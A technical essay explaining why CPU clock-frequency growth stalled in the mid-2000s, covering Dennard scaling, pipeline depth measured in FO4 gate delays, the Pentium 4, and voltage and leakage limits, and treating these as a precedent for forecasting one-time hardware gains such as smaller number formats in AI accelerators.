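# The end of CPU clock-frequency growth as a precedent for one-time hardware gains

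## Clock frequency, transistor scaling and the stall of the mid-2000s

A processor carries out instructions in step with a clock, an electrical signal that alternates between two voltages at a steady rate. Clock frequency is the number of full alternations, or cycles, per second, measured in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions). During each cycle, signals leave one row of storage elements, pass through a chain of transistors (microscopic switches) and settle in the next row before the following cycle starts. Between 1971 and 2004, the clock frequency of Intel's fastest processors rose about five-thousandfold. Over the next twenty years it rose by a factor of 1.6, although manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip.

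A processor's speed is roughly the product of its clock frequency and its instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions it completes in one clock cycle. A 3 GHz processor with an IPC of 2 therefore completes six billion instructions a second. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution*, a technical history centred on Intel's chips, adds a term for the work wasted when a processor guesses which way a program will branch, starts on that guess, and has to discard the results because it was wrong. IPC as defined here already accounts for that waste, because it counts only completed instructions.

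The product of clock frequency and instructions per cycle (IPC) is only a rough guide to speed, partly because chips with different instruction sets need different numbers of instructions for the same job. More importantly, IPC tends to fall as frequency rises, because memory response time depends little on the processor's clock. A 50-nanosecond wait lasts two cycles at 40 MHz and 150 cycles at 3 GHz, and the processor may have nothing useful to do during it. Doubling the clock frequency of a given design therefore less than doubles its speed.

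*The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* estimates that until about 1995, clock frequency and instructions per cycle (IPC) each grew about tenfold per decade in Intel's main line, for a hundredfold gain in performance. IPC then levelled off, because the Pentium Pro of 1995 already executed in parallel nearly all the instructions that ordinary programs allow, and memory was falling further behind the processor. Intel responded by raising clock frequency much faster. Over the next decade, most performance growth came from frequency, which is why it slowed so much when frequency stopped rising.

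### The record from 1971 to 2026

Processors from the Pentium 4 era and earlier had a single rated speed, but manufacturers now publish more than one for each chip. The base clock is the speed specified for sustained work at the chip's base power. The boost clock is the highest speed the chip reaches automatically, usually on one or two cores (a core is one of several processors on the same chip) and only while power and temperature permit. Overclocked speeds exceed the manufacturer's rating, and hobbyists reach the most extreme ones with exotic cooling. The power figures below for older chips are approximate.

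| Processor | Year | Rated or base clock | Boost clock | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 0.74 MHz | – | about 1 W |
| Intel 8088 | 1979 | 5 MHz | – | about 2 W |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 66 MHz | – | 16 W |
| Intel Pentium Pro | 1995 | 200 MHz | – | 35 W |
| Intel Pentium III | 2000 | 1 GHz | – | about 30 W |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2004 | 3.8 GHz | – | 115 W |
| Intel Core i9-14900KS | 2024 | 3.2 GHz | 6.2 GHz | 150 W base, up to 320 W boosting |
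| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X | 2024 | 4.3 GHz | 5.7 GHz | 170 W |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285K | 2024 | 3.7 GHz | 5.7 GHz | 125 W base, 250 W boosting |
| AMD EPYC 9686F (server) | 2026 | 3.4 GHz | 5.0 GHz | 500 W |

The Core i9-14900KS has the highest factory clock rating of any desktop chip in the table, and Intel sold it as the fastest on the market. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Core i9-14900KS Review*, only two of its best cores reach 6.2 GHz, and the chip needs its 320 W power setting, rather than the 253 W one, to reach the advertised speeds. Intel's next generation had lower clock speeds. Wccftech's *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs Have Higher* lists the current Intel and AMD flagships both at 5.7 GHz. Their successors had not raised that figure by late 2026. Notebookcheck reported an engineering sample of Intel's next desktop chip at 5.2 GHz in November, and AMD's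 was "very likely" to arrive in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's one-two punch plan in desktop CPUs is taking shape*.

AMD lists its 96-core EPYC 9686F server processor at up to 5 GHz. AMD launched the processor's family in July 2026, and Rißka (2026) reported in *AMD Epyc 9006 „Venice“* that the company planned to put it on general sale from the fourth quarter. IBM's mainframe processors are faster, but they had already reached 5.5 GHz in 2012.

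Overclockers have pushed a chip that Intel rates at 6 GHz to a record 9,206 MHz, according to Wccftech's *Intel Core i9-14900KF Achieves 9.2 GHz, The Fastest CPU Frequency Ever Recorded*. Heise online's *Record clock speed* explains that a single core has to reach the frequency only briefly for the result to count, and that the cooling (helium in heise's account, liquid nitrogen in Wccftech's) is of no practical use. The record does show that transistors can switch faster than they do in any product if the heat is removed.

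The clock speeds in the table grew about elevenfold per decade from the 4004 to the 8088, almost exactly tenfold from the 8088 to the Pentium Pro, and about 26-fold from the Pentium Pro to the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* gives a hundredfold per decade for the last of these periods, but that rate fits only the steepest part, from a 300 MHz Pentium II in 1997 to a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 in 2002. From 2004 to 2024 growth was about 1.3-fold per decade, and even that figure is generous because it compares a boost clock with the Pentium 4's sustained clock. The base clocks of the 14900KS and the EPYC are lower than the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz, although chips often run above their base clocks. If growth had continued at tenfold per decade after 2004, desktop processors would have reached 380 GHz in 2024.

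The figures in the power column are also not strictly comparable, because the definitions behind them have changed. AMD's *World's Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era*, for instance, replaces the company's older thermal rating with "Default CPU Power", which covers the whole package. Still, the rise from about 1 W to 115 W by 2004 is far too large for changes in definition to explain. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put the limit of air cooling at about 130 W, and the Pentium 4 was close to it. Later chips exceed that figure with larger packages and heavier coolers, but they also spread the heat over many cores. The EPYC's 500 W, for example, works out to about 5 W for each of its 96 cores.

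### The ideal scaling rules and the power formula

For most of this period, higher frequency was a by-product of making transistors smaller. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974. Under these rules, a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor S, including the thickness of the insulating layer under its gate (the electrode that switches it), and lowers the supply voltage by the same factor. The electric field across the insulator is voltage divided by thickness, so it stays the same and the transistor works as before. Engineers also call this constant-field scaling.

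Capacitance, the charge a circuit must move for each volt of change, is proportional to length times width divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of S. Current also falls by a factor of S. The time a circuit needs to switch is voltage times capacitance divided by current. Since all three fall by a factor of S, the switching time does too, and the clock can run S times faster. Each transistor takes up 1/S² of its former area, so S² times as many fit in the same space.

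What this does to heat depends on the formula for switching power,

P = αCV²f

where C is capacitance, V is supply voltage, f is clock frequency and α is the average number of times per clock cycle that the circuit charges and discharges. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in two steps. Charging the capacitance and emptying it again turns an energy of CV² into heat, half on the way up and half on the way down. Multiplying by the number of times this happens per second, αf, gives the power.

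A process generation is one step in chip manufacturing to smaller features, with a name such as 90 nm. From one generation to the next, S is typically 1.4, or roughly the square root of two. The table shows the effects of one such step under the ideal rules and with the voltage unchanged.

| Quantity | Ideal rule | Ideal, S = 1.4 | Voltage fixed, clock still × 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/S | 0.71 | 0.71 |
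| Transistors per area | S² | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Supply voltage | 1/S | 0.71 | 1 |
| Capacitance | 1/S | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | S | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching cycle, CV² | 1/S³ | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit, αCV²f | 1/S² | 0.51 | 1 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |

In the ideal case, each circuit uses half the power and takes up half the area, so power density, the heat produced per unit of chip area, does not change. A chip of the same size then has twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, which gives about 2.7 times as much switching per second without making the chip hotter. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink nearly doubles power density. Even if the clock frequency also stays constant, power density rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation.

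Real chips never followed the ideal exactly. The National Research Council notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 V through the late 1980s and early 1990s for system compatibility. Clocks rose faster than better transistors alone would have allowed, because designers also put less logic into each cycle. In Kogge's approximation, voltage falls by S to the power 0.7 per generation before 2004, instead of by S, and by only S to the power 0.2 afterwards. With clocks rising by S, power density grows by about 22 per cent per generation before 2004, which better cooling could handle for a while, and by about 71 per cent afterwards. Holding the clock fixed after 2004 brings the increase back to 22 per cent, almost exactly offsetting the slower fall in voltage.

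### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and clock growth

People often conflate Moore's law, Dennard scaling and clock growth, but only the last two broke down in the mid-2000s. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not speed or heat. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the count was doubling every year and predicted it would exceed 65,000 by 1975. The usual modern version has it doubling about every two years. Dennard scaling concerns heat. Under it, power density stays constant when transistor size and voltage shrink together. Clock growth is the rise in frequency, which drew on Dennard scaling and on doing less logic in each cycle.

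Transistor counts kept climbing after 2004. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 had about 125 million transistors. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*, gives 203 billion for AMD's new server family, about 1,600 times as many, which is equivalent to a doubling every two years. This comparison overstates the growth per chip, because the AMD product is a package of several chips (the 256-core version has eight for its cores alone, according to Rißka). Transistor shrinking has also slowed. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, an early 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, dates the slowdown to around 2014 and notes that others prefer 2010, while Intel maintains that the law still holds. Even by the earlier date, growth in transistor counts outlasted clock growth by about six years.

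Sources also disagree about when Dennard scaling ended. Kogge picks 2004 and the 90 nm generation, when supply voltage flattened because transistors at lower voltages leaked too much current while switched off. The National Research Council says leakage began to constrain designs one generation earlier, at 130 nm. Shape of Code dates the end of both Dennard scaling and clock-frequency growth to 2007. For clock frequency, 2004 fits better, because Intel had reached 3.8 GHz by the end of that year and its new flagships of 2007 ran at about 3 GHz. Dennard scaling probably did not end in a single year, since supply voltage had fallen more slowly than ideal scaling required for a long time before it nearly stopped falling.

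Shape of Code also argues that Dennard scaling was a necessary condition for Moore's law, because a chip that gained transistors without it would eventually melt. The physics is right, but it does not follow that Moore's law must end when Dennard scaling does. Manufacturers could limit power through other variables in the power formula. They stopped raising f, used the additional transistors for more cores, and left larger parts of the chip idle at any moment, which lowers α. Moore's law could continue for years this way, but without a faster clock in every generation.

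### One-time levers

Supply voltage is an example of a one-time lever, a design variable that multiplies performance when changed but has a floor below which it cannot usefully be pushed, so its total contribution is finite. The energy of each switching cycle depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 5 V to about 1 V cuts that energy by a factor of 25. Every later chip keeps this gain, but it adds to the growth rate only while the voltage is falling. A forecaster who reads the resulting trend as a steady property of the industry will expect another factor of 25 that is not available.

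Over a long enough period, almost any physical variable is a one-time lever, including transistor size, since nobody can build a switch smaller than an atom. The term is useful only with an estimate of how many steps remain and how large a gain each would bring. In 2004, transistor size had many steps left and supply voltage had very few, but nobody could have seen this difference in a chart of past performance.

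Forecasters of AI accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic, now face the same question about number formats. Part of these chips' gains has come from using fewer bits per number, moving from 32-bit formats (FP32) towards 4-bit ones (FP4). A number needs at least one bit, so few halvings remain, and any forecast that extends the past trend depends on how much of that trend came from halving the number of bits.

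## Splitting the clock gain into its causes and counting the steps left

Clock frequency rose partly because transistors got faster and partly because designers chose to put less logic into each cycle. By 2000, Intel's designers had made most of the possible cuts in logic per cycle, at least by one common way of counting.

### Measuring logic in gate delays

A processor handles each instruction in steps, such as fetching it from memory, decoding it, reading the numbers it needs, doing the arithmetic and storing the result. In a pipeline, each step, or stage, has its own hardware, so a new instruction can enter while earlier ones are still in progress, as on an assembly line. Pipeline depth is the number of stages. If designers divide the same work into twice as many stages, each stage contains about half as much logic and the clock can run almost twice as fast. No single instruction finishes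 sooner, but the processor gains speed by having more instructions in progress at once.

To tell this gain apart from that of faster transistors, engineers need a measure of logic that does not depend on the manufacturing process. They generally use the FO4 delay (short for "fan-out of four"), the time an inverter, the simplest logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. A circuit such as an adder takes roughly the same number of FO4 delays in every process generation, while the FO4 delay itself gets shorter. Clock frequency is then

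f = 1 / (N × t)

where N is the number of FO4 delays per clock cycle and t is the length of one FO4 delay. Any rise in frequency is the product of the reduction in N and the reduction in t.

In 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues applied this measure to Intel's processors in *Clock Rate versus IPC*. They took t, the FO4 delay, as 360 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) times the gate length in micrometres, which they read from the name of each process generation. The delay therefore shrinks in proportion to the gate length, as the ideal scaling rules require. The table shows the calculation for the first and last chips they studied.

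| | i486DX2, 1992 | Pentium III, 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 66 MHz | 1 GHz | 15× |
| Clock period | 15,150 ps | 1,000 ps | 15× shorter |
| Process | 0.8 µm | 0.18 µm | 4.4× smaller |
| FO4 delay (360 ps × length) | 288 ps | 65 ps | 4.4× shorter |
| FO4 delays per cycle | 53 | 15 | 3.4× fewer |

Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where faster transistors account for about 55 per cent of the rise and shorter stages for 45 per cent. (The last ratio uses unrounded counts; dividing 53 by 15 gives 3.5.) Over eight years, faster transistors raised the clock frequency by about 20 per cent a year and shorter stages by about 17 per cent, for a combined 40 per cent a year.

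The split is much the same over a longer period. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, by Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, covers Intel's chips from 33 MHz in 1990 to 2 GHz in 2002, a 60-fold rise. It attributes a factor of 8 to the shrink from 1 µm to 0.13 µm and a factor of 7 to the cut in logic per cycle, from 84 FO4 delays to 12. The formula gives nearer 11 for a 2 GHz chip at 0.13 µm, but the split is about even with either number.

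### A floor of about eight gate delays

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far N could still fall by requiring that a processor be able to add two numbers in one cycle and use the result in the next. Programs contain many chains of operations that each need the previous result, and a processor that has to wait an extra cycle at every link loses much of what it gains from a faster clock. The best 64-bit adder they knew of took 5.5 FO4 delays. The cycle must also include time to feed the result back to the adder's input and to store it in a latch, which holds a value from one cycle to the next. They judged that, with these steps included, a cycle of eight FO4 delays would be difficult to achieve and anything shorter might be impossible.

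Going from 15 FO4 delays to eight is a factor of 1.9, less than one halving, and would take a little over four years at the pace of the 1990s. After that, clock speeds could rise only as fast as transistor speeds, and Agarwal and colleagues expected growth to drop to between 12 and 17 per cent a year. Growth after 2004 was nearer 3 per cent a year, because heat kept designers from using the extra speed of newer transistors. Splitting the gain into its causes had correctly shown that one was running out, but the forecast also assumed that faster transistors would keep raising clock speeds.

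The semiconductor industry assumed in its plans that N would keep falling. The 1999 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared 15-year plan of targets, included clock frequencies. Agarwal and colleagues compared these with the clock frequencies that a fixed 16 or eight FO4 delays per cycle would give. The last column of the table uses their formula to convert the roadmap's frequencies.

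| Process and year | Clock at 16 FO4 | Clock at 8 FO4 | 1999 roadmap | FO4 per cycle in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm, 1997 | 0.69 GHz | 1.35 GHz | 0.75 GHz | 14.8 |
| 180 nm, 1999 | 0.97 GHz | 1.93 GHz | 1.25 GHz | 12.3 |
| 130 nm, 2002 | 1.34 GHz | 2.67 GHz | 2.1 GHz | 10.2 |
| 100 nm, 2005 | 1.74 GHz | 3.47 GHz | 3.5 GHz | 7.9 |
| 70 nm, 2008 | 2.48 GHz | 4.96 GHz | 6 GHz | 6.6 |
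| 50 nm, 2011 | 3.47 GHz | 6.94 GHz | 10 GHz | 5.6 |
| 35 nm, 2014 | 4.96 GHz | 9.92 GHz | 13.5 GHz | 5.9 |

The roadmap's clocks reach the eight-FO4 limit in 2005. By 2011 each cycle lasts only 5.6 FO4 delays, which is enough for the adder and almost nothing else. Anyone could have seen the problem by dividing the clock period by the FO4 delay in each row, without knowing anything about heat or leakage.

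The Pentium 4, however, got round part of the adder limit. *Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines*, a 2002 paper by the Intel engineers Sprangle and Carmean, describes how the chip's adder works in half-cycles. It handles the lower 16 bits in the first half-cycle, the upper 16 bits in the second, and the status flags (such as whether the result was zero) in the third. A second addition that depends on the first can therefore start on the lower bits after only half a cycle. The limit of 5.5 FO4 delays applies to designs that complete a whole 64-bit addition before passing anything on.

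### Why performance peaks before the clock does

Deepening a pipeline stops being worthwhile long before cycles become physically too short. Part of each cycle goes on overhead, which consists of latch delay and a margin for clock signals that arrive at slightly different times across the chip. This overhead stays about the same however little logic a stage contains. Sprangle and Carmean put it at 90 ps for the Pentium 4. At 2 GHz a cycle lasts 500 ps, which leaves 410 ps for useful work, or 8,200 ps over 20 stages. Spread over 50 stages, the same work takes 164 ps per stage, and adding the 90 ps of overhead gives a cycle of 254 ps, or 3.9 GHz. Two and a half times as many stages therefore give slightly less than twice the clock speed. Even an unlimited number of stages could not raise it past 11.1 GHz in that process.

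Deeper pipelines also lower instructions per cycle (IPC). When the processor guesses a branch wrongly, it has to refill the pipeline, and a longer pipeline takes more cycles to refill. Reading the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, also takes more cycles because each cycle is shorter. In simulations of a chip similar to the Pentium 4, Sprangle and Carmean found that adding one cycle to the wait for the result of an addition cuts performance by 4.8 per cent on average. Adding one cycle to a read from the level-1 cache (the smallest and fastest) cuts performance by 2.0 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the larger level-2 cache and just under 0.5 per cent for recovery from a wrong guess.

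A small model shows why these costs produce a best depth. Let L be the total logic delay of the pipeline, o the overhead per stage and n the number of stages, so that a cycle lasts L/n + o. Suppose an instruction needs c cycles on average when nothing goes wrong, plus hn cycles for interruptions, where h is the number of interruptions per instruction times the share of the pipeline that each one wastes. The average time per instruction is

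(L/n + o)(c + hn) = Lh + oc + Lc/n + ohn

Only the last two terms depend on n. One falls as the pipeline deepens and the other rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at n = √(cL/oh). The best depth is smaller when programs have more interruptions or the overhead is larger. If the overhead were zero, adding stages would always help, though by less each time.

Hrishikesh and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating 18 standard test programs from the SPEC 2000 suite on a processor resembling the Alpha 21264, a fast chip of the late 1990s. They varied the useful logic per stage from 16 FO4 delays down to 2 and added an overhead of 1.8 FO4 delays: 1.0 for the latch and 0.8 for clock irregularities. When the processor executed instructions strictly in program order, cutting the useful logic from 10 FO4 delays to 6 raised the clock by 50 per cent and performance by about 9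 per cent. With the overhead set to zero, cutting the useful logic from 8 FO4 delays to 4 doubled the clock, but integer programs (ordinary software that does little fractional arithmetic) gained only 18 per cent.

Modern processors execute instructions out of order, starting whichever ones have their data ready. On a simulated processor of this kind, integer programs again ran fastest with 6 FO4 delays of useful logic, or 7.8 with overhead, equivalent to 3.6 GHz at 100 nm. Scientific programs that process large matrices ran fastest at 5.8 FO4 delays including overhead, because they contain fewer dependent steps. The optimum for integer programs stayed at 6 for any overhead from 1 to 5 FO4 delays, whereas the small model predicts a noticeable shift. This may be because the simulated processor can only wait for whole cycles, so small changes in timing often make no difference. Adjusting the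 sizes of the caches and other structures to suit each clock speed raised performance by 14 per cent on average but did not move the optimum.

Hrishikesh and colleagues concluded that deeper pipelines could at most double integer performance over the designs of 2002. They treated this as an upper limit because they had assumed that designers could divide every part of the processor into as many stages as they liked. The issue window, which holds waiting instructions and selects those ready to run, is one part that is hard to divide. They proposed splitting it into segments, and using ten reduced the instructions per cycle of integer programs by about 11 per cent.

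Wires also became slower as they shrank, because a smaller cross-section raises resistance. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a signal would need 170 ps to cross 5 mm of chip at 250 nm and 390 ps at 35 nm. Measured in FO4 gate delays, the crossing time rises from about 2 to 31. At 35 nm, with a clock cycle of eight FO4 delays, a signal could reach less than 0.4 per cent of the chip's area in one cycle.

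To find out what this would do to performance, they simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264 at each process generation from 250 nm to 35 nm, using 18 programs from the older SPEC95 suite. They tried three clock targets: 16 FO4 delays per cycle, eight FO4 delays per cycle, and the 1999 roadmap's target. For each, they tried two ways of coping with slower access to caches and other storage: keeping the structures at their original size and allowing more cycles to reach them, or shrinking them until the processor could reach them in about as many cycles as before. The table gives their results for 35 nm, with performance in billions of instructions per second.

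| Clock target | Clock | IPC, same size | Performance, same size | IPC, shrunk | Performance, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 FO4 | 4.96 GHz | 1.06 | 5.25 | 1.30 | 6.42 |
| 8 FO4 | 9.92 GHz | 0.63 | 6.23 | 0.63 | 6.28 |
| 1999 roadmap | 13.5 GHz | 0.48 | 6.49 | 0.45 | 6.04 |

The clocks in this table differ by a factor of 2.7, but five of the six performance figures lie within 8 per cent of one another. With shrunken structures, the fastest clock gives the lowest performance. After 17 years, the best combination was about 7.4 times as fast as the 250 nm starting point, a gain of 12.5 per cent a year. Processor performance had been growing by 50 to 60 per cent a year, and growth of 55 per cent a year over the same period would have multiplied it by 1,720. Agarwal and colleagues had made favourable assumptions about wires and ignored latch overhead, so they expected real chips of this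 type to do worse. Their result applied only to a single conventional core, and they recommended dividing future chips into separate regions.

### Counting power as well as speed

Higher clock frequencies use more energy, which none of these simulations counted. Srinivasan, Brooks and colleagues at IBM included it in *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance* (2002). They combined a detailed simulator with power measurements from the circuit designs of an existing PowerPC server processor, then varied the pipeline depth. On 21 SPEC 2000 programs, performance alone peaked at 10 FO4 delays per cycle, consistent with the optima of 8 to 11 that they reported from earlier studies. Any pipeline between 8 and 15 FO4 delays per cycle came within 5 per cent of that peak.

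Power rose much more steeply. A deeper pipeline raises both f and C in the formula P = αCV²f, because it runs at a higher frequency and needs latches at every new stage boundary. The number of latches can grow faster than the number of stages, since a boundary in the middle of a calculation may have to store many partial results. A floating-point unit, which handles numbers with fractions, needed nearly three times as many latches at 10 FO4 delays per cycle as at 19. For the whole processor, the equations of Srinivasan and colleagues give about 3.8 times as much switching power at 10 FO4 delays as at 19, before any savings from turning off the clock in idle parts.

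To weigh speed against power, they scored designs by performance cubed divided by watts. Clock frequency is roughly proportional to supply voltage, so power, which depends on V²f, is roughly proportional to the cube of the voltage. The score therefore hardly changes when someone turns the voltage up or down, so it compares the designs themselves. On this measure the best cycle was 18 FO4 delays long, almost twice the length that was best for speed alone. A cycle of 10 FO4 delays scored only half as high.

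A buyer who cares more about power will want a still shallower pipeline. For performance squared per watt, the optimum was 23 FO4 delays, and plain performance per watt fell with every added stage. The optimum also depends on the workload. For a test based on business transactions, which spends more of its time waiting, performance cubed per watt was highest at 25 to 28 FO4 delays. The figure of 18 is therefore specific to one measure and one kind of program, but the best pipeline was shallower under every measure that included power than under speed alone.

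Srinivasan and colleagues also observed that even well-informed buyers tended to choose the processor with the highest frequency, and that design teams responded to this preference. Such a market rewards designers for deepening the pipeline even after doing so brings users little benefit.

### The Pentium 4's clock and performance

Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at 1.5 GHz, using the same 0.18 µm process as the 1 GHz Pentium III. The Pentium 4's pipeline had 20 stages, compared with 10 in the Pentium III, counting up to the point where the processor discovers a wrong branch guess. AMD's competing Athlon had 11, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Pentium 4 Processor*. Two of the Pentium 4's 20 stages only carried signals across the chip, and MicroDesign Resources (2000) believed no earlier pipeline had such stages.

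| Processor | Process | Clock at launch | Pipeline stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III (for comparison) | 0.18 µm | 1 GHz by 2000 | 10 |
| Pentium 4 "Willamette" | 0.18 µm | 1.5 GHz | 20 |
| Pentium 4 "Northwood" | 0.13 µm | 2.0 GHz | 20 |
| Pentium 4 "Prescott" | 0.09 µm | 3.4 GHz | about 30 |

The Pentium 4's designers knew that they were trading IPC for frequency. In *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, Hinton, Sager and colleagues wrote that a 50 per cent increase in frequency might bring only 30 per cent more performance, which implies a 13 per cent drop in IPC. They considered the trade worthwhile, and for users it was, as long as the chip could run at the higher clock. They had aimed for a clock more than 1.6 times the Pentium III design's on the same process, so doubling the number of stages yielded much less than double the frequency. Before the launch, AnandTech's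 *Hyper Pipelined Technology* advised readers not to be too impressed by the new clock speeds.

Benchmarks show how far performance lagged behind clock frequency, but comparisons must account for what else changed. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* divides each chip's score on SPECint_base2000, a test of general-purpose integer programs, by its clock in megahertz. For one version of the Pentium III, this ratio fell from about 0.45 at 0.6 GHz to 0.38 at 1.1 GHz, so performance rose by about 55 per cent while the clock rose by 83 per cent. The pipeline was the same throughout, so the shortfall came mainly from memory that could not keep up.

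Comparisons across generations are less clear. A Prescott at 3.4 GHz scored about 1,400, or 0.41 per megahertz, slightly more per megahertz than the 1.1 GHz Pentium III, even though its pipeline had three times as many stages. But the Prescott also had a level-2 cache four times as large and a much faster connection to memory. These improvements made up for the performance lost to the longer pipeline, so a chart of clock speed against performance for Intel's chips alone would not have shown that loss.

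AMD's Athlon 64, a rival chip of the same period, achieved about the same score of 1,400 at 2.25 GHz, so Intel needed a 51 per cent higher clock for equal performance. Pipeline depth explains only part of this difference. *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* attributes the Athlon 64's efficiency mainly to its on-chip memory controller, which connects the processor directly to memory.

Prescott's clock speed is stronger evidence that deepening the pipeline could add little more frequency. According to *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (2004), Intel's engineers lengthened the pipeline so that the chip could run at higher frequencies than the original design allowed. The previous version had reached 3.2 GHz at 0.13 µm in 2003. If FO4 delay had shrunk in proportion to the process, moving to 0.09 µm would have allowed 4.6 GHz with no extra stages.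 With about ten extra stages, the chip stopped at 3.8 GHz because it ran too hot. The deeper pipeline lowered IPC and produced none of the expected frequency gain.

### How the choice of unit changes the count

The FO4 counts above are only as accurate as the estimate of the FO4 delay, and sources differ on that by more than a factor of two. For a 0.18 µm process, the formula that Agarwal and colleagues used gives 65 ps, while Sprangle and Carmean, who worked at Intel, used about 25 ps. The same clock period therefore contains about 2.6 times as many FO4 delays under the second estimate.

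| Clock at 0.18 µm | Clock period | FO4 delays at 65 ps | FO4 delays at 25 ps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, 1 GHz | 1,000 ps | 15 | 40 |
| Pentium 4, 2 GHz | 500 ps | 7.7 | 20 |
| Sprangle and Carmean's optimum, about 4 GHz | about 250 ps | 3.8 | 10 |

The formula gives a 2 GHz Pentium 4 fewer than eight FO4 delays per cycle, which Agarwal and colleagues had thought might be impossible. But MicroDesign Resources reported that Intel had demonstrated that speed by August 2000, and expected the chip to reach it before moving to a smaller process. The formula probably overstated the delay of Intel's transistors. Hrishikesh and colleagues, who used the same formula, acknowledged that the effective gate length in Intel's highly tuned processes could differ substantially from the nominal one. They argued that this would change only the frequency corresponding to their optimum, not the optimum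 number of FO4 delays.

That exception is a large one when forecasting frequency. Sprangle and Carmean found that performance kept rising until the pipeline had about 52 stages and the clock had doubled. They estimated that this, combined with larger caches, would make a processor 35 to 90 per cent faster than a Pentium 4. Srinivasan and colleagues convert this optimum to 9.9 FO4 delays, which looks close to the 7.8 of Hrishikesh and colleagues. But at 0.18 µm, 7.8 FO4 delays of 65 ps each correspond to 2 GHz, while 9.9 delays of 25 ps each correspond to 4 GHz. The Pentium 4 had therefore already reached its best pipeline depth by the first estimate, but could still double its clock by the second.

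The unit also affects the split between causes. Hinton and colleagues compared Intel's designs as if the company had built them all in the same process. The 486 and the original Pentium would have run at about the same clock, and the design behind the Pentium III at about 1.5 times that clock. By this comparison, shorter stages contributed a factor of only 1.5 to the 15-fold rise from 1992 to 2000, and better manufacturing contributed about 10. Using 288 ps for the FO4 delay at 0.8 µm and Intel's 25 ps at 0.18 µm gives a similar split, 11.5 from transistors and 1.3 from shorter stages. The factor of 3.4 in the original calculation is a remainder that includes everything the nominal gate length does not explain, such as gates shorter than the process name suggests and better circuit design.

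The number of steps left also changes. At 25 ps per FO4 delay, the Pentium III was two halvings away from the best pipeline depth for speed, about 10 FO4 delays per cycle. It was only slightly more than one halving away from 18, IBM's optimum with power included, assuming that IBM and Intel measured the FO4 delay in much the same way. The 2 GHz Pentium 4, at 20, was already close to that optimum. Agarwal and colleagues had also arrived at about one halving, but they used a longer FO4 delay and a minimum cycle length that wasn't based on power, so their answer was right partly by luck. A forecaster who corrected the FO4 delay but still left out power would have expected another doubling of the clock, as Sprangle and Carmean did.

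## Checking the physical limits behind the trend: voltage, leakage and heat

Once deeper pipelines could add little more speed, only faster transistors could keep raising the clock frequency. Each process generation still made transistors faster, but a chip could use the extra speed only if its heat output per square millimetre stayed about the same. Under the ideal scaling rules, that required several quantities to shrink together. A forecaster in 2000 could have listed these quantities and looked for the physical limit on how far each could shrink.

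| Quantity | Change needed per generation | What limits it | Steps left in 2000, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor length and width | ÷ 1.4 | Size of atoms, cost of manufacturing | Many |
| Gate insulator thickness | ÷ 1.4 | Current passing through very thin layers | Two or three |
| Threshold voltage | ÷ 1.4 | Thermal energy of electrons | One or two |
| Supply voltage | ÷ 1.4 | Threshold voltage | One or two |
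| Heat removal | None, if the others hold | Cost of cooling, about 130 W with air | A factor of about four |

Supply voltage was the main concern. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, and temperature sets a lower limit on the voltage that better manufacturing cannot change.

### Why the threshold voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches by raising or lowering an energy barrier between two contacts. With no voltage on the gate, the barrier is high and few electrons cross. Raising the gate voltage lowers the barrier, and at the threshold voltage the transistor switches on. It then carries a current roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage, so lowering only the supply voltage slows the circuit.

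Switching time is proportional to supply voltage divided by current, and current is treated here as proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. With a supply of 1.0 V and a threshold of 0.3 V, the switching time is 1.0/(1.0 − 0.3) = 1.43 in arbitrary units. Cutting the supply to 0.7 V roughly halves the switching energy but raises the switching time to 0.7/(0.7 − 0.3) = 1.75, about 22 per cent longer. To restore the original speed, the threshold has to fall by the same proportion as the supply, to 0.21 V.

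A lower threshold also lets more current leak through a transistor that should be off. Electrons in a warm crystal have a range of energies, and the share with enough energy to cross the barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. With zero volts on the gate, the National Research Council's formula for the leakage current reduces to

I = I₀ × exp(−qVₜ / nkT)

where Vₜ is the threshold voltage, q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), T is the temperature in kelvins and I₀ is a constant for the type of transistor. The number n describes how well the gate controls the barrier. It would be 1 if the whole gate voltage acted on the barrier, but some of it acts on the silicon underneath, and n is generally about 1.3.

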